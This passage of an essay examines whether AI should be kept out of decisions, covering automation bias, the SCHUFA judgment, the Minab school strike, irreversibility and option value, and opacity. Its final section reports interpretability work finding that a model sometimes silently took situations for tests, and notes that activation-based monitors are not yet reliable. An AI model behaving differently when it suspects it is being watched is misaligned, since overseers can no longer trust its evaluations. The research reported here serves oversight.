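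Evidence attached to the advice can help or mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

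In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, since a plausible mistake is easier to support and harder to spot.

There is little evidence that giving people more time helps them resist wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when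 doing so took extra work.

People may defer to AI more often as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Walton adds that people stop checking a machine with a good record because trusting it is reasonable. A rule that reserves the final decision for a human could therefore exclude less as AI improves, even if the rule stays the same.

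### When people reject good advice

People also reject correct advice. In 171 of the cases that Chanda and colleagues studied, the physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right. The physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of those cases.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably far too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. This is close to the 516 the researchers counted, so they seem to have included trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change anything.

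*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites field studies of American judges who receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Judges often overrode recommendations to release, which increased detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An override may be correct, because a judge may know something the score leaves out, but that could hardly justify the racial difference.

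Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If a system gets a share *e* of yes-or-no cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but overturns a share *w* of its correct answers, then *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. For example, a reviewer of 10,000 parole recommendations might correct 65% of the errors and overturn 1% of the correct answers. She would reduce the number of errors from 1,000 to 440 if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but increase it from 100 to 134 if the system is wrong 1% of the time.

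Medical trials hint at this problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial published that year found that doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not necessarily better than AI alone.

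Whether catching errors justifies keeping a person in charge therefore depends on how capable the machine is. Once the machine is good enough, a reviewer who thinks for herself may make the results worse. Anyone who still wants her to decide needs another reason, such as who has the authority to decide.

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely. He concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. The first conclusion now looks too broad, since the physicians in the 2026 study corrected almost five times as many answers as they spoiled. But he sensibly proposes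 requiring an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

### The SCHUFA judgment

European law has one way of dealing with automated decisions that a person merely signs. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone credit because of their score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about the applicant, because the lender was free to decide for itself.

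The EU Court of Justice rejected the argument that only the lender's final decision counts in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the credit agency would not have to.

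The Court looked at what determined the outcome instead of who acted last. By that reasoning, if a parole board refused 98 of every 100 prisoners whom a system scored as dangerous, whatever else was in their files, the score would be the decision. (This is only an analogy, because a separate EU directive covers criminal justice.)

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so it is unclear whether a lender that also looks at income and bank statements meets that standard. The judgment also doesn't ban credit scores, since Article 22 has exceptions. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

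### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182, most of them children.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base. Officers at US Central Command, which was conducting the strikes, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

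American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated attack plans. AI thus contributed to at least the first two steps of a decision, and probably the third.

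Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike on an Iranian school. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people working with old information. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, in which officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline goes further than that list, in which AI is one of several contributing causes.

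Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

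The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Nobody has publicly established whether Maven selected the school or passed on an old database entry, what the approving officer saw, or how long that officer had to consider it.

The strike is therefore weak evidence that AI causes such errors, but better evidence about whether human approval prevents them. If a person did approve the target, requiring that approval did not prevent the strike, even on the account most favourable to AI. Semafor notes that public information and satellite images showed a school with its own entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva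 World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could help if the new checks use different data, but it also gives AI a larger role before approval.

### A test for a real human decision

These cases suggest five conditions for a rule that claims to reserve a decision for people:

- **Independent information.** The board member can read the prisoner's file and question him, as well as reading the software's summary.
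- **Time.** She has long enough to do so before she must sign.
- **Competence.** She knows enough about parole, and about the system's typical mistakes, to recognise bad advice.
- **Practical freedom to refuse.** Refusing does not require a special report, slow her down so much that she misses a quota, or damage her career.
- **Actual refusals.** She sometimes decides against the advice.

The first four conditions make a real decision possible, and the fifth is evidence that they hold in practice. If a board member would refuse one recommendation in a hundred, she would have only about a 5% chance of approving 300 in a row. A long run of agreement therefore needs an explanation, which may be that the system is nearly perfect and gives her little to refuse. Refusals are not proof of judgement either, since someone who refuses at random would also meet the fifth condition.

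A prison service could tell these cases apart by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones, as the experimenters did, and making sure no one acts on them. It could also have the decision-maker record her own view before she sees the software's advice. She could still change her mind, but the service would know how often she did so after seeing the advice.

Meeting all five conditions takes a lot of work. A board member who reads the whole file, for example, saves little time by having a summary. An institution that adopts AI to get through more cases will be tempted to drop the conditions that make the human decision real.

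### Chains of human decisions

One objection to this test is that many decisions made without AI would also fail it. A minister signs dozens of papers drafted by officials, and a busy judge may adopt a clerk's draft after a quick look. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. By the American account, officers had the wrong location for the intended target, and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at its old address.

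Experiments also support the objection. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, advice from the well-trained human analyst changed the most answers.

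If the rule is meant to prevent mistakes, the objection succeeds. A parole board that approves reports without scrutiny is no safer when a human clerk writes them than when an AI does, and a government concerned about unread recommendations should be concerned about those written by people too.

But the test is meant only to show whether a rule has kept AI out of a function. If a judge signs a clerk's draft without reading it, the clerk has in effect made the decision. That may be improper, but a person still weighed the case, and the judge can ask that person why they decided as they did. If an AI wrote the draft, nobody has weighed the case. The judge may still take the blame, but the AI has performed the function that the rule was supposed to keep it out of.

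This reply depends on people doing the earlier work themselves. A clerk with forty cases to prepare may ask a chatbot for a draft and check it no more carefully than the judge will. Both would then have approved the judgment without either deciding the case, and a rule that binds only the judge would not cover the clerk's use of AI.

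## Irreversibility as a reason for exclusion

One common reason for excluding AI from a function altogether is that nobody could undo its mistakes. A state cannot reverse the execution of an innocent prisoner, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it later. But human mistakes can be just as permanent, so excluding AI in particular requires some further argument.

### What "irreversible" means

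An outcome is irreversible in the plainest sense if nobody can undo it, even if someone pays compensation. Death is the standard example. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts a loss as irreparable if a remedy exists but is not enough.

An outcome can also be irreversible because undoing it would cost too much. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal. Their examples include the use of force, binding court rulings, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that spreads by itself. On this definition, irreversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that people can restore even a lost forest if they pay enough. Someone therefore has to decide how high a cost is too high.

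Finally, people may lose the ability to undo a decision that would otherwise be easy to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of schools that can't stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Similarly, a hospital can cancel its contract for software that reads scans, but if it stopped training radiologists ten years ago, it has nobody to take over.

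### From irreversible harm to a ban on AI

In 2026 Usman Zafar proposed that AI should never have final authority where a decision "can cause irreversible harm". His examples are death, lasting disability, ecological damage beyond recovery and indefinite loss of liberty. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) places decisions with irreversible consequences in a "Non-Delegable Core" that governments may not hand to algorithms "regardless of technical capability". UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is less strict. Its wording, as quoted in Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, is that AI should not make life and death decisions "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions.

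The reasoning behind such proposals goes roughly like this:

1. Every decision-maker, human or machine, sometimes gets a case wrong.
2. Institutions can tolerate mistakes largely because they can correct them afterwards, for example on appeal.
3. If the harm is irreversible, a correction comes too late for the victim.
4. So institutions should be stricter about who may make decisions that can cause irreversible harm.
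5. So AI should never make them.

The other steps are equally true of surgeons and generals, so the last step doesn't follow without a premise about how AI differs from them. Zafar's premise is that AI cannot bear responsibility, accept sanctions or take part in moral repair, and therefore, according to the fuller abstract in *Governance*, cannot legitimately hold such authority. This argument is about accountability, and irreversibility only makes accountability more important. Two premises more closely related to irreversibility are that people don't yet know how reliable an AI system is and that copies of the same system make the same mistakes.

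### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a precise account of why ignorance and irreversibility together call for caution. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but they cannot restore it once it has been logged. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because the authorities can still act on anything they learn in the meantime. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from related ideas.

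The same calculation applies to handing a function to AI. Suppose a system is sound with probability 0.9. A sound system gains 10 in each of two periods compared with leaving the work to people, while an unsound one causes a single irreversible loss of 100. The institution can delegate now, or wait one period and learn whether the system is sound.

| Choice | If sound (0.9) | If unsound (0.1) | Expected value |
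|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then delegate | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate now, if withdrawal is possible after a loss of 20 | 20 | −20 | 16 |

Waiting has an expected value of 9, compared with 8 for delegating now. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines the quasi-option value as the difference between the value of waiting and that of the better of the two immediate commitments, which here is 1. If the institution can withdraw an unsound system after losing 20, it does better to start at once.

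This argument supports delaying delegation until the institution has learned more about the system, not permanent exclusion. Never delegating is worth 0, which is less than either delegating now or waiting to find out whether the system is sound. Waiting is justified only if testing is accurate enough. If testing caught only 80% of unsound systems, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7, and the institution should delegate now. If the institution would learn nothing, it would have no reason to wait, as the OECD notes.

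Economists disagree about whether we can learn more about AI's dangers by waiting to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a technology's dangers become known over time, however few people use it. In their model, the expected loss from adopting AI in a sector rises with the probability that the sector won't be able to switch back. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, and that it may help to prohibit AI in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk is low enough.

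*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, so a regulator learns nothing about them by waiting. If adoption is reversible, even a regulator who expects a loss at first may do best to adopt AI quickly, provided the expected loss is not too large, because early use shows whether to continue. If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that limited adoption can be best.

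Which assumption is better depends on the function. A prison service could run a parole system on real cases for years without acting on its output and learn a fair amount, though it would never learn how the prisoners it kept inside would have behaved. Nobody can collect real cases of nuclear launch, so the case for exclusion there has to rest on the size of the possible loss. If the loss in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, delegating now would be worth −82, and the system would need a better than 98% chance of being sound for delegation to break even.

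Option value is a capability-dependent reason for exclusion, since it disappears once people know that a system is sound. But more powerful AI can also strengthen it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from misuse grows with the technology's capabilities, and find that when potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should generally spread more slowly. A regulator would therefore have more reason to wait if a model became more capable without becoming better understood.

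*Metis AI* (2026) adds that AI may handle irreversible choices badly. An optimiser chooses actions according to a loss function, the formula that scores its results. If the formula leaves out the value of keeping options open, the optimiser will commit too early. This fault is plausible in a system that trades shares or buys land, but designers could reduce it by adding a penalty for irreversible acts, so it hardly justifies a permanent ban.

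### Everyday losses, omissions and human error

Almost every act is irreversible in some respect. Sunstein observes in the 2008 paper that someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that time forever. A parole board that wrongly refuses a prisoner and releases him two years later can't give him those years back. If this were enough for exclusion, AI could do almost nothing. Sunstein considers the size of a loss as well as its permanence. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but the loss is too small to call for special precautions.

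Zafar's list of serious harms avoids the worst of this problem, but it oddly includes indefinite loss of liberty and apparently not a fixed sentence of thirty years. The words "can cause" also make the rule very broad. An implanted defibrillator decides within seconds whether to shock its wearer's heart, and a wrong decision can kill. If its software used machine learning, Zafar's rule would forbid it unless a person approved each shock, and the patient might die before the approval came.

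A patient can also die because the defibrillator fails to deliver a shock. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear energy, which carries its own irreversible risks. Often both options involve irreversible losses, and waiting then has a downside that the simple example leaves out. If leaving the work to people for another period caused an extra permanent loss of 2, waiting would be worth only 7, and the institution should delegate now.

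Irreversibility is thus most useful as a guide when one option keeps the others open. A court that imprisons someone convicted of murder, rather than executing him, can still release him if new evidence appears. A hospital with one liver and two dying patients has no such option, because the patient it doesn't choose may die, and both may die if it waits. In that case, the hospital can't use the permanence of the harm to decide whether a doctor or a program should choose.

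Human errors are no easier to undo than a machine's. Suppose surgeons who decide for themselves remove a healthy organ in two of every thousand operations, and surgeons who follow a program do so in one. The patient can't get the organ back in either case. Irreversibility makes each error more serious, whether a person or a machine makes it, so it is a reason to prefer whichever makes fewer errors, including a machine once there is good evidence that it is more reliable.

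### Copies that make the same mistake

A defender of exclusion can reply that human errors at least vary from person to person, since two judges seldom share exactly the same blind spot. Ten thousand copies of one model all have the same blind spots.

Shu and Wei give a formula for how risk accumulates over many actions. If each of N actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With 10,000 actions and a risk of one in 10,000 each, the probability is about 63%. The formula assumes that errors are independent given the state of the system. A flaw shared by all copies of the AI could easily violate that assumption. If the copies always failed together, the probability of any loss would be only one in 10,000, but all 10,000 actions would then go wrong. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

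Correlated failures matter when many failures at once do more harm than the same failures spread out, even though correlation doesn't make a model less accurate on average. An electricity grid can usually cope with the loss of one power station, but if every station ran the same model and shut down on the same evening, the grid would collapse. Correlation matters less when decisions come one after another, and it can even help. When a hospital discovers a flaw in a model, the developer may be able to correct every copy within days, which nobody can do with ten thousand doctors. The correction only helps if someone notices the flaw before the model has decided most of the cases.

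People can err together too, for instance when they all use the same outdated database. The obvious remedy for correlated errors is variety. A regulator could limit the share of decisions that any one model makes, or require a second opinion from a different model. Gans also considers the benefits of more diverse AI architectures. Variety may not remove every shared fault, because models trained on much the same data may fail in the same way, as programs written from the same faulty specification do. Still, the risk of correlated errors is a much better reason to limit dependence on a single model than to keep all AI out of a function.

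### Many reversible decisions

Decisions that are each reversible can together cause an irreversible change. A hospital that uses software to read its scans could return the work to radiologists next month. But if every hospital uses software for twenty years, the country may have too few radiologists left to reverse the policy. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* describes a similar concern on a larger scale. The group uses the term "Silicon Boundary" for the point at which the scale or nature of AI begins to erode something societies need, such as working institutions or trust between people. Crossing these boundaries may lead to tipping points.

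An exclusion limited to irreversible decisions would not prevent this. Shu and Wei's own theory illustrates the difficulty. They measure a decision-maker's control by how many decisions it makes, how much those decisions matter, how far they reach and what share of them takes effect without real outside reversal. They would set that share to zero for AI in every irreversible decision. They would also bar AI from directly controlling critical resources and let it expand its own powers only slowly, under outside review. They present a theorem that a human institution keeps the greatest control under these three conditions.

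The proof, however, compares AI with people only in the areas that the conditions already reserve for people, and it sets no limit on AI's control elsewhere. A city could meet all three conditions and still let AI allocate every school place, welfare payment and building permit, until no official remembered how to make those decisions. To remain able to reverse course, the city would need to keep some staff in practice, perhaps by having them decide a tenth of the cases themselves. This would limit AI's share of the work but not exclude it from the work entirely.

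### The death penalty in American law

Courts in the United States have spent half a century working out what follows from the finality of execution. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court set aside several death sentences, and Justice Stewart called the penalty "unique in its total irrevocability". He objected that courts imposed it so rarely and haphazardly that receiving it was like being struck by lightning, but he did not conclude that the Constitution forbids it in all circumstances.

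Four years later, in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote that death, because it is final, differs from life imprisonment more than a hundred-year sentence differs from one of a year or two, and that there is a "corresponding difference in the need for reliability". They rejected a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, because it ignored the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. On the same day, the Court upheld a Georgia law that guided juries' discretion instead of removing it.

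A mandatory death sentence is a very crude algorithm whose only input is a conviction. The three-justice plurality in *Woodson* objected to what this procedure left out. A modern AI system could take in a prisoner's whole life story, so that objection would not necessarily apply to it. The justices also appealed to respect for humanity, which could support a case for human judges, but that would be a different argument from the one about finality.

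In 2002, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, treated the risk of irreversible error as a reason to abolish the death penalty. He wrote that continuing to use it was "tantamount to foreseeable state-sponsored murder of innocent human beings", the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. An appeals court reversed him that December and, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, said that only the Supreme Court could change the law on this point. Go Syfert's *United States v. Alan Quinones*, a collection of later citations to the appeal ruling, quotes a passage acknowledging that any judicial system is fallible and that innocent people might die without a chance of exoneration.

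Under American law, irreversibility thus leads mainly to stricter procedure, and people known to be fallible still make the decision. The equivalent for AI would be a demanding performance threshold. Opponents of the death penalty may think the courts drew the wrong conclusion, but Rakoff's conclusion wouldn't support excluding AI in particular either, because he wanted to stop the executions regardless of who ordered them.

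### Making the act reversible

An institution can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse instead of changing who makes it. It can release a prisoner with an electronic tag, hold a large payment for two days, or switch off a power line in stages. In the numerical example, a system that the institution can withdraw after a loss of 20 is worth 16, compared with 9 for waiting, so making withdrawal possible is worth up to 7. The same precautions also catch human mistakes, so their benefit doesn't depend on who decides.

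A decision that could be reversed in theory may stand because nobody looks at it again. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, by Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, estimates that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States would eventually be exonerated if they all stayed under that sentence indefinitely. Most of them leave death row and receive life sentences instead. An innocent prisoner then has more time to prove his innocence, but his chance of exoneration drops sharply. The threat of execution seems to be what makes lawyers and courts look for mistakes.

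A two-day hold on payments would likewise achieve little if the customer heard about the payment on the third day. Someone has to look for errors while they can still be corrected, and have the power to correct them.

Some acts, such as amputating a leg, can't be done in a reversible way. An institution that wants to use AI for such acts can still require approval beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that checks before irreversible actions can reduce particular risks, but adds that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A surgeon who examines the patient before reading the software's recommendation has a good chance of meeting those conditions, unlike one who first sees the recommendation in the operating theatre, with the patient already under anaesthetic.

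## Opacity as a reason for exclusion

A surgeon reviewing a program's recommendation to amputate will want to know the reasons for it, but often nobody can explain them. People call such systems opaque, or "black boxes", and some think opacity alone should exclude them from serious decisions. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wrote that it was "not acceptable to deploy" AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues cite this recommendation as an example of the view they oppose in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019).

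The word "opacity" covers three complaints:

- a person gets no reasons for a decision about them;
- engineers cannot explain how the system produces its output;
- nobody can predict what the system will do in conditions that its developers did not test.

Each complaint about opacity can be true without the others, and each supports a different rule. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, yet they could predict its effects fairly well. A physicist can write down the equations for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) and still be unable to predict where it will be in a minute.

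| Complaint | Rule it supports | Example of AI the rule would keep out |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons for the person | Whoever decides must give reasons that the person can check and contest | A parole score that nobody can explain to the prisoner |
| No account of the mechanism | Designers may not rely on a component that they cannot verify | A neural network as the only protection on a pressure vessel |
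| No prediction beyond the tests | The system may work only in conditions that its tests represent | A network that assesses warnings of nuclear attack |

A duty to give people reasons for decisions about them would not exclude an opaque neural network from controlling a pressure vessel's valve, because that task involves no decision about a person. A prisoner is owed reasons, but he gains little if the engineers understand how his score was produced and the prison service tells him nothing.

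Some AI systems are opaque only because their developers keep the method secret. In 2016 Eric Loomis complained to Wisconsin's Supreme Court that he could not check the accuracy of COMPAS, a program that had scored his risk of reoffending, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using the scores, with warnings about their limits. A legislature could end such secrecy by requiring disclosure, so it is a poor reason for excluding AI.

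### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use models that people can understand from the start. One of her examples is a short list of rules that a computer learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts about as well as COMPAS. Defendants could apply the rules themselves and show if the court had counted too many previous offences.

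Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to keep a black-box model and add a second program to explain it. The explanation can only approximate the original model, because an exact copy would be just as hard to follow. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that such approximations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. That is plausible for a doctor who has other evidence about the patient. An approximation is much less useful to a prisoner who wants to show that a score was wrong, since he might use his appeal to attack a factor that the model never used.

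Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, add that researchers developed machine learning mostly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements. They would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if "absolutely necessary", and doubt that they ever are. They also complain that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. One of their examples is Google's decision, during the 2018 California wildfires, to replace the US government's air quality index with an outside company's black box. But anyone could have compared that model's output with air measurements without understanding how it worked.

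Rudin's argument supports excluding black boxes, but not AI in general. Her list of rules is itself a product of machine learning, and it would answer all three complaints reasonably well. If an interpretable model can do a task as accurately as a black box, opacity is a reason to choose the interpretable model, not to reserve the task for people.

### London's reply from medicine

What if the black box is more accurate? The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should then generally prefer it. His argument goes roughly like this:

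1. Explanations are good evidence in fields such as bridge-building, where engineers know most of the relevant causes.
2. Medicine is different, because doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why.
3. Plausible medical theories are often false, so careful trials are better evidence than explanations.
4. A system that has done well in such trials can therefore deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.
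5. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will harm patients.

Lithium supports the second step, since doctors have used it to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure how it works. London supports the third with the example of radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed that this theory was wrong.

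London would have regulators approve each black-box system only for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, and only after trials comparing it with current care. He would then have hospitals keep checking its accuracy. In the terms used earlier, these are licensing requirements and performance thresholds, and they directly address the complaint about untested conditions.

London and those who side with Rudin would draw different lessons from a well-known case. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct, but only because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct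 how it handled asthma. London replies that the network accurately predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision for which nobody had tested it.

London is right about the mistake, but a readable model makes it easier to notice. Testers can only check for problems they think of, while a doctor who reads "asthma lowers risk" in the model will see at once that something is odd.

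Other writers on medicine take positions in between. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that designers have a reason to build such systems because clinicians may prefer them, and an accurate system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

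Whether an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one depends on the data. A short list of rules can make good use of age and number of convictions because each is informative on its own. A scan consists of millions of pixels, none of which means much alone. Rudin's argument for interpretable models is therefore strongest for courts, and London's argument for putting accuracy ahead of explanation is strongest for radiology.

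### Whether people are more transparent

Zerilli and colleagues object that people are opaque too. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, then sincerely cite the applicant's income. People explain their decisions by reporting their beliefs and aims, and even judges aren't expected to describe the workings of their brains. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for the same kind of explanation from machines, and that demanding more is a double standard, especially if it means using a less accurate system.

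Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, people who want opaque AI to be more transparent are mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

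The second premise seems to me the weaker one, because people have other grounds for trusting each other. We know a lot about how human judgement fails, for example through tiredness, prejudice or a wish to please. A judge who has handled five hundred cases sensibly is very unlikely to double a sentence because someone scanned the file at a lower resolution. Neural networks that classify images, however, sometimes change their answers after alterations a person would not notice. The double-standard objection therefore works well against a demand to see a system's inner workings, but less well against the complaint about how it behaves in untested conditions.

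According to *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026), people who ask a court to explain a decision want a description of the factors that actually produced it and a justification for accepting it. They also want the two to match, which Cox calls alignment. A judge who always ruled in favour of attractive women could write a sound opinion each time, but the losing side would still have grounds to complain because the opinion would not give the real reason for the ruling.

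An AI decision can lack understandable reasons in two ways. The model may be too complex for anyone to tell which factors it used, or the factors may be clear but make no sense as reasons, as when a model predicts reoffending from the time of day a prisoner makes phone calls.

Cox argues that careful, honest judges also often fail to provide it, because they are sometimes unsure what they should do. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that a statute requires five years in prison, and 40% likely that it allows no more than four. She also thinks that a year of unlawful imprisonment would be much worse than a year of undue leniency. She might reasonably impose four years. Her opinion would argue that four years is the legal maximum, without mentioning the odds or the stakes behind her decision. If even good judges write such opinions, alignment gives no reason to prefer them to machines.

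She is equally critical of the reply that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever makes it, which depends on someone knowing what "better" means. Engineers usually have to set a machine's objective in advance, and a machine with a fixed objective may be unable to allow for the possibility that the objective is wrong. If they told it to apply the more likely reading of the statute, it would impose five years every time, no matter how serious the injustice would be if that reading were wrong.

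Cox thinks the real choice is between settling such doubts with one rule for many cases and settling them case by case. Self-driving cars need general rules because a collision leaves no time to deliberate, whereas courts may exist partly to confront hard cases. She offers no general answer. Her article weakens opacity as a reason for keeping judges human, but it also shows that a good record does not settle whether they should be.

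A defender of human judges could ask for less than alignment and require only an argument that an appeal court can test on its merits. A language model can write such an argument too, but a prisoner who reads it still cannot tell whether the stated reasons had anything to do with the result. The complaint about reasons therefore depends on what engineers can find out about how the model produced the result.

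### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to put these numbers into words. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, although they did become more informative as it went on.

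Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers supported the finding with other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this has proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

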